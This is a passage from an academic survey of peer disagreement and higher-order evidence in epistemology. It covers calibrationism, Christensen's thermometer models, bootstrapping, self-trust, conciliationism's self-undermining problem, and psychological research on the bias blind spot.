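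Thinking about the dials tells the pilot what their reflective credence is. The pilot normally treats that credence as an expert opinion, so their instantaneous credence rises to match it. When ground control calls, the pilot stops treating opinions reached during the flight as expert, and their instantaneous credence returns to 0.5. Throughout, the pilot was unsure what they would conclude on reflection. A fact about what they would conclude isn't a rule about how they ought to use the instrument, so the trap doesn't arise.

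The reflective credence still breaks the rule of conditionalization. On the ground, careful thought would have led the pilot to conclude that, given these readings, there would probably be enough fuel, even if the pilot were short of oxygen at the time. In the air, after the warning, no amount of thought will persuade the pilot of this. Schoenfield explains the change with a deliberately silly comparison. Suppose your "paper-credence" is the opinion you would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. If someone moves a newspaper forecasting rain out of your reach, your paper-credence in rain changes even though you have learned nothing. A reflective credence likewise includes information you would get only by thinking, and a pilot who may be short of oxygen can no longer get it that way.

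The comparison makes the violation look harmless, but it also shows how modest the repair is. Schoenfield offers the repair as a sketch of what people do when they give up a belief after such a warning, not as a theory of ideal rationality, and it doesn't explain when they ought to give up the belief. In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield (2022) is pessimistic about finding a principle that recommends giving up belief in cases like the pilot's without also recommending scepticism about everything. The pilot has a statistic about how often people in this condition go wrong, which a general sceptic doesn't offer. That seems to make the difference, but it is hard to state a principle that explains why.

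### Does a human thermometer have to end up at 0.5?

The instrument view is alarming partly because it seems to imply that anyone who loses faith in their own judgment must become completely undecided. White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* discusses a rule with this result. According to Sliwa and Horowitz's *Respecting All The Evidence*, the rule is that if you conclude p from some evidence, your credence in p should equal how reliable you would have expected to be beforehand. Reliability here means a propensity to get things right, not a past record, so a good thermometer could give a string of wrong readings through bad luck and still be reliable.

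Under this rule, a pilot who expects to be right half the time should have a credence of 0.5 in whatever they conclude. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that the rule commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how likely something was to begin with. For example, the spectator who is right about 90% of horse races should be only 69% confident that an outsider won, but the rule tells them to be 90% confident.

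The same correction makes the position of a human thermometer less bleak. Schoenfield cites White, along with Pittard and Isaacs, for the result that learning that an instrument is worthless should undo only the change in confidence it caused. Suppose the pilot knows that ground crews load enough fuel for the longer route on 80% of these flights. If the pilot's reasoning about the dials turns out to be worthless, the pilot's confidence that there is enough fuel should return to 0.8. The change may still be large when someone has little besides their own reasoning to go on.

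*Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) gives a more flexible rule that uses calibration curves. A calibration curve shows how often claims of some kind are true at each level of a person's confidence in them. The forecaster whose 80% predictions came true 65% of the time has found one point on such a curve. Under Roush's rule, if your credence in a claim is x, and the objective probability of the claim when you have that credence is y, then your credence should become y, which means that underconfident people should raise their credences.

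Roush derives this rule from the Principal Principle, according to which your credence in a claim should match what you take to be its objective chance. Roush also argues that you can be confident of a claim and suspect that your confidence is misplaced without being incoherent, because the laws of probability don't specify how your credences should relate to objective probabilities. But you would be violating the Principal Principle, which you can correct by following Roush's rule.

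The pilot rarely knows enough to draw a curve. Ground control may be able to say only that half of all pilots at this altitude are short of oxygen. For such cases, Roush takes a weighted average:

revised credence = (x × chance you are reliable) + (m × chance you are not)

Here m is the credence you should have in the claim if your original credence is unreliable. Roush uses 0.5 for a pilot who has no idea which way any error would go.

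| Original credence | Chance that it is unreliable | Revised credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.745 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The revised credence depends a good deal on m. If a pilot knows that 80% of these flights have enough fuel, 0.8 would be a better value for m than 0.5, and the revised credence in the second row would be about 0.9.

The rule applies to other people's credences as well as your own, and it doesn't always give both sides the same weight. Roush considers a friend who says you each owe $500 for dinner. As with Elga's $280 dinner, that answer is so improbable that you can treat both of you as thermometers and still have little reason to change your own answer.

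Whether Roush's rule escapes the original problem depends on what else you know. The Principal Principle applies only if you have no better information about the claim than its chance. Someone who knew for certain what the dials supported would have better information and could ignore the calibration curve. Real pilots don't know this independently of their own reasoning, so the rule suits them better than it suits the ideal thinker.

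### Being a good thermometer

White's and Roush's rules both start from the opinion you actually formed. Sliwa and Horowitz argue that this ignores whether you formed it well. In their example, Anton, a doctor, studies a patient's records and correctly concludes that the patient needs dose B. His colleague Anna studies the same records and wrongly concludes that it is dose A. A cook then tells them both that he has put mushrooms in their food that leave doctors only 60% likely to choose the right dose. Under White's rule, each should now be 60% confident in their own choice, and both would be fully rational. But Anna has misread the records, and a warning about mushrooms does not seem to make up for that.

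Sliwa and Horowitz prefer a rule that applies the 60% to whichever dose the records support, so that Anna too should be 60% confident in dose B. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* presents both options as unattractive. If you start from your own judgment, almost any belief counts as rational as long as your confidence matches your expected reliability. If you start from what the evidence supports, it is unclear what would motivate the rule. Anna thinks the right dose is A, and learning that she is slightly better than chance seems an odd reason for her to favour B.

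Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, uses a logic puzzle to examine the same choice. Carmen learns from a perfectly reliable source that Karla went to a party if and only if Kayla didn't, and that either Kayla went or the twins Layla and Lola both did. She correctly concludes that if Layla didn't go, neither did Karla. Then she learns that someone has given her a drug that makes people wrong about such puzzles 20% of the time. Christensen thinks she should lower her credence in that conclusion to about 0.8.

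His Simple Thermometer Model explains this result. On this model, Carmen should set aside her reasoning about the party and ask how likely the conclusion is, given that someone with her record, on this drug, became very confident of it. The model also allows for evidence that a person tends to be underconfident or is prone to wishful thinking, just as one can correct for a thermometer that reads too high in direct sunlight. A friend's disagreement counts as further evidence about how reliable Carmen's thinking was.

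Christensen accepts that following this model isn't enough to make someone rational. He says they also have to be a good thermometer. He describes Dex, who has the same poor record on the drug as Carmen but puts his mistakes down to bad luck. Dex treats himself as a thermometer, but because he consults his inflated opinion of his own reliability, he stays as confident as before.

The simple model also doesn't cover Elena, who learns about the drug before she looks at the puzzle. She never becomes very confident of the conclusion, so she has no original credence to correct. Christensen's Idealized Thermometer Model instead starts from the credence that the premises actually support, whether or not anyone has formed it. Elena should then ask what credence is rational if someone with her evidence about her own reliability had reached the credence the premises support. She ends up at 0.8, like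 Carmen. Dex should use the reliability that his record supports, which should also bring him to 0.8.

Leydon-Hardy (2016), in *Some Resistance to the Idealized Thermometer Model*, objects that the idealised model gives less guidance than the simple one. The simple model tells you what to believe, at least in the cases it covers, but to apply the idealised model you need to know what your evidence supports, which is what you are unsure about when you doubt your reasoning. Leydon-Hardy also suggests that the idealised model is incomplete in much the same way as the simple one.

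Christensen's answer draws on Kelly's point that people are very fallible about what their evidence supports, even when they haven't been drugged. Rationality can still require them to get this right. Elena can do her best by noticing what the premises seem to support and allowing for the drug. If her logic is sound, she will reach the credence the model prescribes, although she can't be sure that she has. Christensen leaves open whether this is enough guidance.

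The objection matters more in some cases than in others. When two peers disagree over a yes/no question with nothing else to go on, the expected reliability of your judgment is exactly 50%. Each answer then gets a credence of 0.5, whether you start from your own conclusion or from what the evidence supports. Anna's case is different, because a doctor who is right 60% of the time needs to know which dose is 60% likely to be correct.

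The idealised model has a stranger consequence, which Christensen accepts. Suppose Elena learns that her drug is so strong that people who take it almost always reach the opposite of the right answer. The premises seem to her to prove the conclusion, so she infers that they probably disprove it and has very low credence in it. The model prescribes this low credence because the premises really do prove the conclusion and her evidence about the drug reverses it. But Elena thinks the premises disprove the conclusion. If she applies the model on that basis, she must think that the rational credence for her is very high, so she is confident that she ought not to have the low credence that the model in fact prescribes.

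Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, by analogy with acting against your own better judgment. Christensen defends it in this case. Elena cares about being right, and she has reason to expect that a fully rational response to her evidence would mislead her, so it makes sense for her to hold a belief she considers accurate but irrational. He also grants that even Carmen violates a requirement of logic, since she is less confident of a conclusion than of the premises that entail it. He thinks any theory that gives weight to higher-order evidence will sometimes impose conflicting requirements on a person.

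### What has been shown to be impossible

Schoenfield's result is that a thinker cannot do all four of these things: update by conditionalization, match their credences to what they expect to be rational, start out undecided about what the dials support, and hold that the dials support an answer by themselves. Schoenfield gives up the idea that the pilot is undecided about what is rational. Christensen allows requirements of rationality to conflict, and other philosophers accept exceptions to conditionalization. On all of these responses, the pilot should still become less confident.

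Some philosophers, including Michael Titelbaum and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, instead reject that verdict. Doing so removes the formal difficulties but has a serious drawback. If 100 pilots with these dial readings were reasoning at chance and all stayed 90% confident in their own conclusions, only about half of them would be right. A pilot deciding whether to fly on to Los Angeles could clearly use that fact, even if nobody has found a tidy formal model of how to use it.

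The result also doesn't justify favouring your own opinion over a peer's. Suppose that instead of interpreting the dials, the pilot asks an equally able co-pilot, who says that the dials support "enough fuel". If the pilot started at 0.5 on the support claim and uses the same bridge principle, the same problem arises. The dials alone would support neither answer, and the pilot would already disbelieve what the co-pilot reports. The problem comes from treating any judgment about what is rational as a reading, whoever makes it, so it gives the pilot no reason to trust their own judgment more than the co-pilot's.

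## Does self-trust license dogmatism?

People are dogmatic about a question if they protect their answer from evidence against it. Schoenfield's cocky pilot does this by using the fuel calculation to dismiss the oxygen warning. Critics suspect that arguments for self-trust would let everyone reason this way. If you have to rely on your own judgment, it may seem that you can dismiss any friend who disagrees with you, since you judge that they are wrong.

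### Using the disputed reasoning

Christensen's Independence principle forbids this move. When you decide how seriously to take your friend's answer of $45, you may not rely on the reasoning that led you to $43. The principle is hardest to defend when ignoring a friend seems sensible. Suppose you write the sum out, check it, and then repeat it on a reliable calculator in several ways, getting $43 each time. Your friend appears to do the same and announces $45. Many people think you should stay almost as confident as before. The philosophers Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey think cases like this count against Independence, because your only reason to suspect your friend seems to be that $45 is the wrong answer.

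Christensen replies that you can defend your confidence using only facts about how the two of you reached your answers. Two sober people who check a simple sum this carefully will almost never disagree, so one of you may be joking, lying, drunk or only pretending to check. You know that you are serious and feel clear-headed, but you can't be as sure about your friend. Lackey calls this knowledge about yourself "personal information". You could have worked out this argument before you saw the bill, so it doesn't assume that $45 is wrong.

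Personal information makes much less difference when you both do the sum once in your heads. Suppose people get one in ten mental sums wrong, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that your friend is joking or confused in a way you can rule out for yourself. If you disagree, the chance that the mistake is your friend's is only just over 50%. But if mistakes survive careful checking only once in 100,000 times, a joke or confusion becomes by far the most likely explanation, and the mistake is about 99% likely to be your friend's.

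This argument rarely applies to politics or philosophy, because it depends on disagreement being strange, and careful people often disagree about controversial questions.

Christensen admits he hasn't settled what counts as the reasoning behind a belief. A rule against using the answer itself would be too weak, because you could still say, "The share before rounding is $42.60, so it can't be $45." But if your friend accepts $42.60 and still says $45, it seems fair to use that figure. He tentatively suggests setting aside whatever you have good reason to think is in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples to the principle and endorses a version designed to avoid them.

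### Ten disagreements and no results

Elga objects to favouring your own opinion for a different reason. It would let you learn, without any test, that you are the better judge. Suppose you and a friend, whom you have always considered an equally good judge, disagree about the winners of ten horse races, and nobody tells you the results. If you are entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time, you should expect to have been right about seven of the ten. If the races are independent, there is an 85% chance that you were right more often than your friend and only a 5% chance of the reverse. After 100 such disagreements, you could be practically certain that you had done better.

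Your friend could reach the opposite conclusion from the same ten races. Elga considers it absurd to gain evidence of your ability by treating your own verdicts as correct, even if you have in fact judged the races much better than your friend. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is flawed because it checks your judgment only against itself.

A defender of egocentric weighting could say that you always expected to be right in 70% of your disagreements with this friend, so you learn nothing new about your ability from the ten races. This is coherent, but it means that you never regarded your friend as a peer. You also need a reason for the 70%, and in the restaurant case, your checks with the calculator support 50% instead.

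### Keeping the original evidence in play

Elga concludes that only the Equal Weight View avoids bootstrapping. Kelly agrees that the bootstrapping argument counts against giving your own opinion extra weight, but denies that it counts against the Total Evidence View, which has no rule that you should favour yourself.

In one of Kelly's cases, two people study the same evidence about a hypothesis. You give the hypothesis a credence of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and a colleague gives it 0.8. If the Equal Weight View means splitting the difference, you should both move to 0.5. Kelly objects that the original evidence then no longer matters, because the two opinions alone determine what you should think. On the Total Evidence View, you should consider the original evidence alongside both opinions. The disagreement is a reason for both of you to be less sure, but the original evidence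 still counts against the hypothesis, so you should both end up between 0.2 and 0.5. Your colleague must therefore move much further than you.

With more peers, opinions make up a larger share of the total evidence. If enough people have formed their opinions independently, Kelly thinks the original evidence will hardly matter, and the Total Evidence View will support almost the same conclusion as the Equal Weight View.

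Kelly allows you to lower your opinion of a peer because of how they answer the disputed questions. Suppose another student impresses you at the first meeting of a seminar, but for the rest of the semester you find their arguments flimsy and their replies to objections weak. You may reasonably stop regarding them as your peer if their arguments really are that bad. Kelly thinks a complete ban on such reasoning would make it too hard to discover that you had overestimated someone.

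But the student's arguments may be good, and you may be too committed to your own view to see it. Kelly concedes that this might feel exactly the same to you as judging them correctly. The Total Evidence View does not excuse dogmatism, since it implies that your lower opinion of the student would be unreasonable in this case. But it does little to help you tell whether you are being dogmatic, because you have to judge the student's arguments to find out whether you are judging them fairly. Kelly replies that no plausible theory can guarantee that people will discover their mistakes by reflecting.

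Kelly also turns the complaint about bootstrapping against the Equal Weight View. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.3, but your credence is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.9. If you split the difference, you both end up at 0.8. Kelly finds it hard to believe that two people can make baseless opinions reasonable just by meeting and comparing them.

Christensen agrees that 0.8 would be unreasonable, but denies that conciliationism implies otherwise. Conciliationism is a view about how to respond to one piece of evidence, a peer's opinion. You can respond correctly to that opinion and still have an unreasonable belief because you misjudged the rest of the evidence.

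Kelly had considered a similar reply and objected to it. In the earlier case, you start at 0.2 and your colleague at 0.8. If you both move to 0.5, you have the same credence and the same evidence, so it is hard to see how your credence could be reasonable and your colleague's not. Christensen answers that the same facts can count differently for different people. You can check your reasoning against your colleague's opinion, but not against your own. You judged the original evidence correctly, and your colleague's misleading opinion then gives you a reason to move up from 0.2. Your colleague has two reasons to come down to 0.2, the original evidence and your opinion, and doesn't respond fully to either by stopping at 0.5.

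The Total Evidence View is harder to defend in cases of arithmetic. With a $71 bill and a 20% tip, the share must be $43. Christensen argues that if you give this reasoning its full weight, your friend's answer shouldn't lower your confidence at all, even if a crowd of people who had proved themselves brilliant at arithmetic all got $45 too. To take seriously that you may have made a mistake, you have to set your calculation at least partly aside, and Christensen thinks the same is true of less conclusive reasoning.

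Kelly accepts that it is unclear how the Total Evidence View applies to calculations. In one example, two people add ten numbers as someone calls them out, and get different totals. Neither remembers the individual numbers, so Kelly thinks they should split the difference. But if they went through a written list together and still disagreed, Kelly thinks whoever had reasoned correctly could be fairly confident of their total. That seems right if the person who added correctly can point to a step the other got wrong. But if each can only repeat that their own total is correct, neither has given the other a reason to trust it.

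### People who disagree about almost everything

Enoch defends some question-begging as necessary to avoid radical scepticism, which is a reasonable concern. According to Barker (2020), any principle that requires you to revise your beliefs in some kind of disagreement also forbids you to keep relying on the practices that led you to the disputed belief. If someone disputed nearly everything you believe, you might have no practices left to rely on.

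Christensen imagines a man in an aluminium-foil hat who says that most people are deluded. The man has just seen Elvis's image in his waffle, and Elvis told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. He disputes your belief that you are sane, so under Independence you can't use that belief against him. But his opinion obviously shouldn't worry you much.

Independence determines how you should assess the man, but not how far you should then revise your beliefs. One possible rule is that you should revise them unless you have independent reason to think you are more reliable than the person who disagrees. Under that rule, the man could make you give up almost everything, because he disputes any reason you could offer. Christensen prefers a rule that you should revise to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as reliable as you are. You have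 very little reason to think that of the man, so you can largely ignore him. At the restaurant, your friend's record gives you a strong reason to revise. Christensen's rule therefore lets you resist scepticism without begging the question, which undermines Enoch's defence.

Oddly, under Christensen's rule, the more issues someone disagrees with you about, the less their disagreement may count. Elga reaches a similar result while defending the Equal Weight View against the objection that it would make people give up all their controversial opinions. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the other questions they have discussed, such as whether human beings have souls and when it is permissible to withhold treatment from terminally ill infants. Even if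 Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on this question. If she thinks Beth is wrong often enough, the Equal Weight View even requires her to become more confident when Beth disagrees.

Beth can reason the same way about Ann. So political opponents could both accept the Equal Weight View and become more certain the more they argued. Elga says people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and will often have to defer to others much more than they do now. For example, if Ann and Beth disagreed only about abortion and a few closely related questions, Ann might have to give Beth's opinion a lot of weight.

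Ann could try to set aside her views on the whole cluster of questions at once, but Elga says she would then have no definite opinion of Beth. Christensen is less sure, because Ann may still know that Beth is honest and intelligent and has considered the arguments. He thinks the reason to revise your opinion weakens gradually as the dispute widens, which seems more realistic than Elga's answer. On his view, Ann has less reason than the diners to revise her opinion, but she may still have some.

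Kelly objects that Elga's advice depends on the order in which you learn things, even if you end up knowing the same facts. Suppose you and a friend agree about many moral questions and disagree about many others. If you learn about the disagreements first, you may never regard your friend as a peer, so you can keep your opinions. If you learn about the agreements first, you will regard your friend as a peer, and the ban on bootstrapping will then prevent you from using the disagreements to revise that judgment.

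A conciliationist can avoid this problem by considering all the answers together, as with Schafer's two lists. If you update by conditionalization, you reach the same result whichever facts you learn first. But Ann still can't tell whose answers contain the errors without information about herself and Beth that doesn't come from scoring Beth's answers against her own.

### Is self-trust valuable in itself?

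Robert Pasnau defends self-trust without requiring you to think you are more reliable than your peer. According to Peter, Pasnau accepts that a peer's disagreement gives you an epistemic reason to adjust your belief, meaning a reason that bears on whether the belief is true. He also grants that you have no epistemic reason to trust yourself more than your peer. But people form most of their beliefs by trusting their own faculties, and Pasnau thinks this trust has a value that can give you a reason to keep an opinion, even though it isn't evidence that the opinion is correct.

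Pasnau rejects the claim that self-trust requires you to favour your own belief. He defends the weaker claim that, in some disagreements, it "would not be wrong" to give a peer's views "significantly less weight". The weaker claim avoids Elga's bootstrapping argument, because you can admit that you are no more likely to be right than your peer. But then it is unclear why you should believe your own answer rather than your peer's, and Peter asks what kind of reason Pasnau has in mind.

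Peter agrees that something other than evidence can justify self-trust. She treats trust as a practical stance, a way of relying on someone that doesn't have to involve any belief about what they will do. You can trust a friend to remember an agreement without predicting that they will. You have good practical reasons to trust your own faculties in this way, because you can't act rationally without forming beliefs about your situation.

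According to Peter, these practical reasons justify self-trust only when you have no evidence that your faculties are unreliable. You rely on your faculties to find out the truth, and self-trust would no longer serve that purpose if practical benefits could outweigh evidence that your faculties had failed. In Peter's hiring panel example, you might rank the candidates and then remember reading about implicit bias in hiring. You would then have a reason to reconsider your ranking, even if it would be convenient to treat the matter as settled. Peter thinks your colleague's very different ranking can give you the same kind of reason.

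Peter doesn't say that every disagreement has this effect. If you and a peer have slightly different credences and the evidence supports both, you may have little reason to doubt yourself. You have more reason when one of you believes a claim, the other denies it, and the evidence supports only one answer.

Peter's reply is convincing about how confident you should be. Valuing your independence doesn't make your answer of $43 more likely to be right, and you would lose money if you bet as though it did. But the value Pasnau describes could be a reason to think a question through for yourself, or to keep working on an unpopular idea. A scientist can spend years on a hypothesis while agreeing with most colleagues that it is probably false.

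### Must conciliationists give up conciliationism?

Conciliationists face a similar charge of dogmatism. Kelly and other able philosophers reject the Equal Weight View. If its supporters regard these opponents as peers, the view seems to require them to be much less confident in it. They can't reply that their opponents' rejection of good arguments shows a blind spot. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that a defender of equal weight could use this reply to dismiss anyone.

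Weatherson made the main argument in 2007 and illustrates it with a story about two baseball fans. Apollo thinks there is a 70% chance that an injured player, David Ortiz, will play that day, which is what the evidence supports. Telemachus, his peer on baseball, says 30%. Apollo's friend Adam has recently converted him to the Equal Weight View, so Apollo moves to 50%. Another friend, Tom, then persuades Telemachus of the right-reasons view. Two of the four friends now accept the Equal Weight View and two reject it, so Apollo's credence in that view should be 0.5.

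Apollo now has a problem, because the Equal Weight View advises a credence of 0.5 that Ortiz will play and the right-reasons view advises 0.7. If Apollo thinks each view is equally likely to be correct, it seems that his credence should be

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6

Apollo can't coherently apply the Equal Weight View to disagreements about both baseball and the view itself. Weatherson argues that Apollo could have a credence of exactly 0.5 that Ortiz will play only if Apollo were certain that the Equal Weight View was correct.

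Weatherson makes two objections to the suggestion that Apollo simply accept 0.6. The first is that the Equal Weight View was attractive because meeting halfway seemed right, and nobody finds it obvious that you should move a quarter of the way towards a peer. The second is that Apollo couldn't stop at 0.6. Tom and Telemachus give the Equal Weight View a credence of 0 and see no reason to move because of a disagreement. If Apollo keeps splitting the difference with them while they stay at 0, his credence in the view halves each time, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and on towards 0.

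This second argument seems to count the same disagreement repeatedly. Apollo already knew that Tom and Telemachus rejected the Equal Weight View and could have predicted that they wouldn't move, so their refusal gives him no more evidence than a second look at the same thermometer would. The first part of the argument is harder to answer, although Weatherson later saw it as an objection to one possible motivation for the Equal Weight View rather than to the view itself.

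Elga later responded to the self-undermining problem by proposing that you should be conciliatory about almost everything, but not about the correct way to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exception isn't arbitrary, because any fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to support itself. Elga compares such a rule to a consumer magazine that also reviews other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but tells readers to follow a rival that recommends a different one, they can't take all its advice.

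This shows that a rule can't coherently require you to follow a different rule, but it doesn't justify confidence in any particular rule. Someone who believed everything in their horoscope could exempt that policy from criticism too. The exception also conflicts with the usual arguments for conciliationism. People can be wrong about disagreement as easily as about other difficult subjects, and dismissing a critic of your theory because the theory is true begs the question. Weatherson asks why, if we may stand firm about a theory of disagreement, we may not do so about some other question.

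In *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013), Christensen responds that if self-undermining refuted conciliationism, it would also refute almost every other view of disagreement, and many views on which you should take evidence of your own errors seriously. For example, suppose a lack of oxygen damaged a pilot's reasoning about how to respond to a lack of oxygen. The pilot would then have some reason to doubt the rule "be less confident in your calculations when you are short of oxygen", but it would be foolish to ignore the rule for that reason.

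In *disagreement 1*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen says he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. But he suspects he is still "a bit more confident" in it than he should be by the view's own standard.

Conciliationists therefore have to trust their own judgment somewhere, as Enoch's regress would suggest. The diners don't have to settle the philosophical debate first, because they have a record showing that they are right equally often when they disagree. Nobody has a comparable record for theories of disagreement, so it is much harder to say how confident Christensen should be. This also suggests an answer to Weatherson's question. You may sometimes stand firm about another subject, but not when you have a good record showing that the other person is right as often as you.

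### Saying what would lower your confidence

Your self-trust may have become dogmatic if you can't say, before you hear from anyone else, what would make you less confident. This is a better test than whether you feel you are following the evidence, because a dogmatic person may feel that too. The careful diner can pass the test, since the diner would be less confident if a third person checked the bill and also got $45. The cocky pilot can't name any warning that would matter, because the pilot can always reply that the calculation was correct.

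Probability theory supports part of the test. If a peer's agreement would make you more confident, their disagreement must make you less confident. Suppose you and a peer are each right 90% of the time, your errors are independent, and you have a credence of 0.9 in your answer to a yes/no question. There is an 82% chance that your peer will agree, which should raise your credence to about 0.988. There is an 18% chance that they will disagree, which should lower it to 0.5. Before you ask, your expected credence is

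0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9

Your expected credence after asking whether someone agrees with you should equal your current credence, 0.9. If you planned to stay at 0.9 after a disagreement, your expected credence would be about 0.97, so you could expect to become more confident just by asking, whether or not you were right.

The test of naming evidence that would change your mind can be too easy to pass, because a dogmatist can name something that will never happen. The evidence has to be something you could realistically come across, and more likely to turn up if you are wrong than if you are right. You also have to respond to it if it turns up. Peter notes that people tend to trust their own faculties even when they have evidence that they shouldn't.

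A person can pass the test and still give a peer too little weight. Someone who says, "I'll move from 90% to 85% if you disagree," is somewhat open to other opinions, but in the restaurant case they should move much further. The test detects only a refusal to respond to evidence. You need something like your friend's track record to work out how large the response should be.

For philosophical questions, you may have to look for a different kind of evidence. Kelly discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation about the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford thought the distinction was important, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it, as Harvard's leading philosopher did. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident.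 An Oxford philosopher who wanted to avoid dogmatism could ask what people think when they study the arguments without having been taught by either side. If most of them rejected the distinction, the philosopher should become less confident in it.

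## How well do people judge when to trust themselves?

According to Peter, you may rely on your own faculties unless you have evidence that they are unreliable. This permission would rarely apply if everyone already had such evidence. Machuca thinks we all do, and cites psychological experiments in which people misjudge their abilities, overlook their biases and change their verdicts for no good reason.

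Evidence that people make mistakes applies equally to you and your friend, so it doesn't favor either answer to the restaurant bill. It may still be a reason to be less sure of $43 before your friend has said anything. Egocentric weighting requires a reason to think you are more reliable than your peer, so evidence about how people compare themselves with others is more relevant to it. Many people believe they have such a reason because they think they are less biased than whoever disagrees with them.

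### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students to rate how prone they and the average American were to eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might really be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students from the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases individually.

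The second group did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings, either at the time or when they miss the deadline. Similarly, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport thought themselves less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in yourself, and about equally prone to the rest. But the hard-to-notice biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so vanity could explain part of the pattern. Pronin and colleagues think that vanity and the difficulty of noticing these biases both contribute.

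In another of their studies, 91 Stanford students rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average student. They then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves above average, and were asked how they would score on an objective measure. Of the 79, only 24% said they would score less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

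Some of the students who stood by their ratings may have been right. If "average" means the middle of the group, and the 91 students were typical of Stanford, about 46 of them could have been above average. But 60 defended their ratings, so at least 14 or so were wrong to rate themselves above average. Each of the 60 could hope to be among those who were right, which is why learning about the effect did so little to change their minds.

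The last experiment was closer to a disagreement between peers. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student told they had done well thought the test was more valid than their partner did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students in these pairs rated the influence of their partner's score on the partner's opinion of the test at 4.30, and that of their own score on their own opinion at 3.57. Nearly all the difference came from the students with high scores, who thought their partners were making excuses. When the researchers asked instead whether each opinion was "self-protective", the difference was not significant.

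### Looking for bias in the wrong place

Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed an explanation for why people overlook their own biases in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts and motives, but judge whether others are biased by their behavior. Since most biases work unnoticed, people find no sign of them when they look inward and conclude that they are being objective.

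Pronin describes their experiments in a later review. In one, everyone who took the social intelligence test received a low score and then thought aloud about whether the test was any good. Observers saw more bias in the people who criticised the test more harshly, with a correlation of 0.48. The test-takers' own ratings of their bias did not correlate significantly with how harsh they had been. Half of the observers also heard recordings of the test-takers' thoughts, but they saw just as much bias as the others.

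Feelings can mislead people in the same way. In another experiment that Pronin reports, students at an elite American university read about a plan to mark down applicants from the Northeast. The plan irritated students from the Northeast, who took their irritation as a sign that they might be biased. But the experimenter had told some of them that the purple paper the questions were printed on annoyed people. These students gave themselves lower ratings for bias than the other Northeasterners did, although the remark had no bearing on whether they were judging the plan fairly.

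Only 3 of the 27 test-takers who thought aloud showed any awareness that they might be biased. Suppose half the people in your position are biased, one in nine of the biased people notices it, and no unbiased person mistakenly concludes that they are biased. If you look inward and find no bias, the chance that you are biased falls only from 50% to about 47%. Your opponent can look inward too, and will probably also find no bias.

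This limits how you can use Lackey's "personal information". After the careful check with the calculator, you could reasonably suspect your friend of joking, because you would know if you were joking, but you can't rule out your own bias that way. If you and a colleague disagree about which candidate to hire, feeling impartial is hardly any evidence that the colleague is the biased one.

### How strong is the evidence?

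The original samples were small, but the main result has held up. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the comparison with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after registering their plans in advance. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others, with a d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 1.00, which is large. Unlike the Stanford students, they also rated themselves as less prone to ordinary shortcomings such as procrastination, but this gap was much smaller, with a d of 0.34.

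In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) found smaller gaps, with d between 0.40 and 0.45, in two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. They doubt that the gap mainly reflects poor self-knowledge. The questionnaires typically begin by saying that psychologists have found that people show a certain tendency. Participants who then attribute it to the average respondent may just be repeating what they have read, but they can't learn from it whether they show the tendency themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, and only 50% rated themselves above it. Mandel and colleagues also point out that the first Stanford group rated their parents about as free from bias as themselves.

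This may explain part of the gap in the questionnaires. It doesn't explain why people judged a particular partner's opinion to be more biased than their own, or why observers took harsh criticism of the test as a sign of bias but the critics themselves did not. It also doesn't fully excuse the participants, because if you accept that people generally have a certain bias, and you know of nothing that makes you an exception, you should expect to have it too.

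Mandel and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that introspection causes the blind spot. Participants said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. Those who relied more on introspection had slightly larger blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation. However, these findings depend on people's reports of how they reached their judgments, and if introspection is as unreliable as Pronin thinks, those reports may also be wrong.

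Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (2012), by Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich, extended the research to classic errors of reasoning and found that people with higher cognitive ability had somewhat larger blind spots. Its main measure of ability was self-reported college entrance scores. Mandel and colleagues used a reasoning test instead and found the same pattern, with a weak positive correlation of 0.20 in both experiments.

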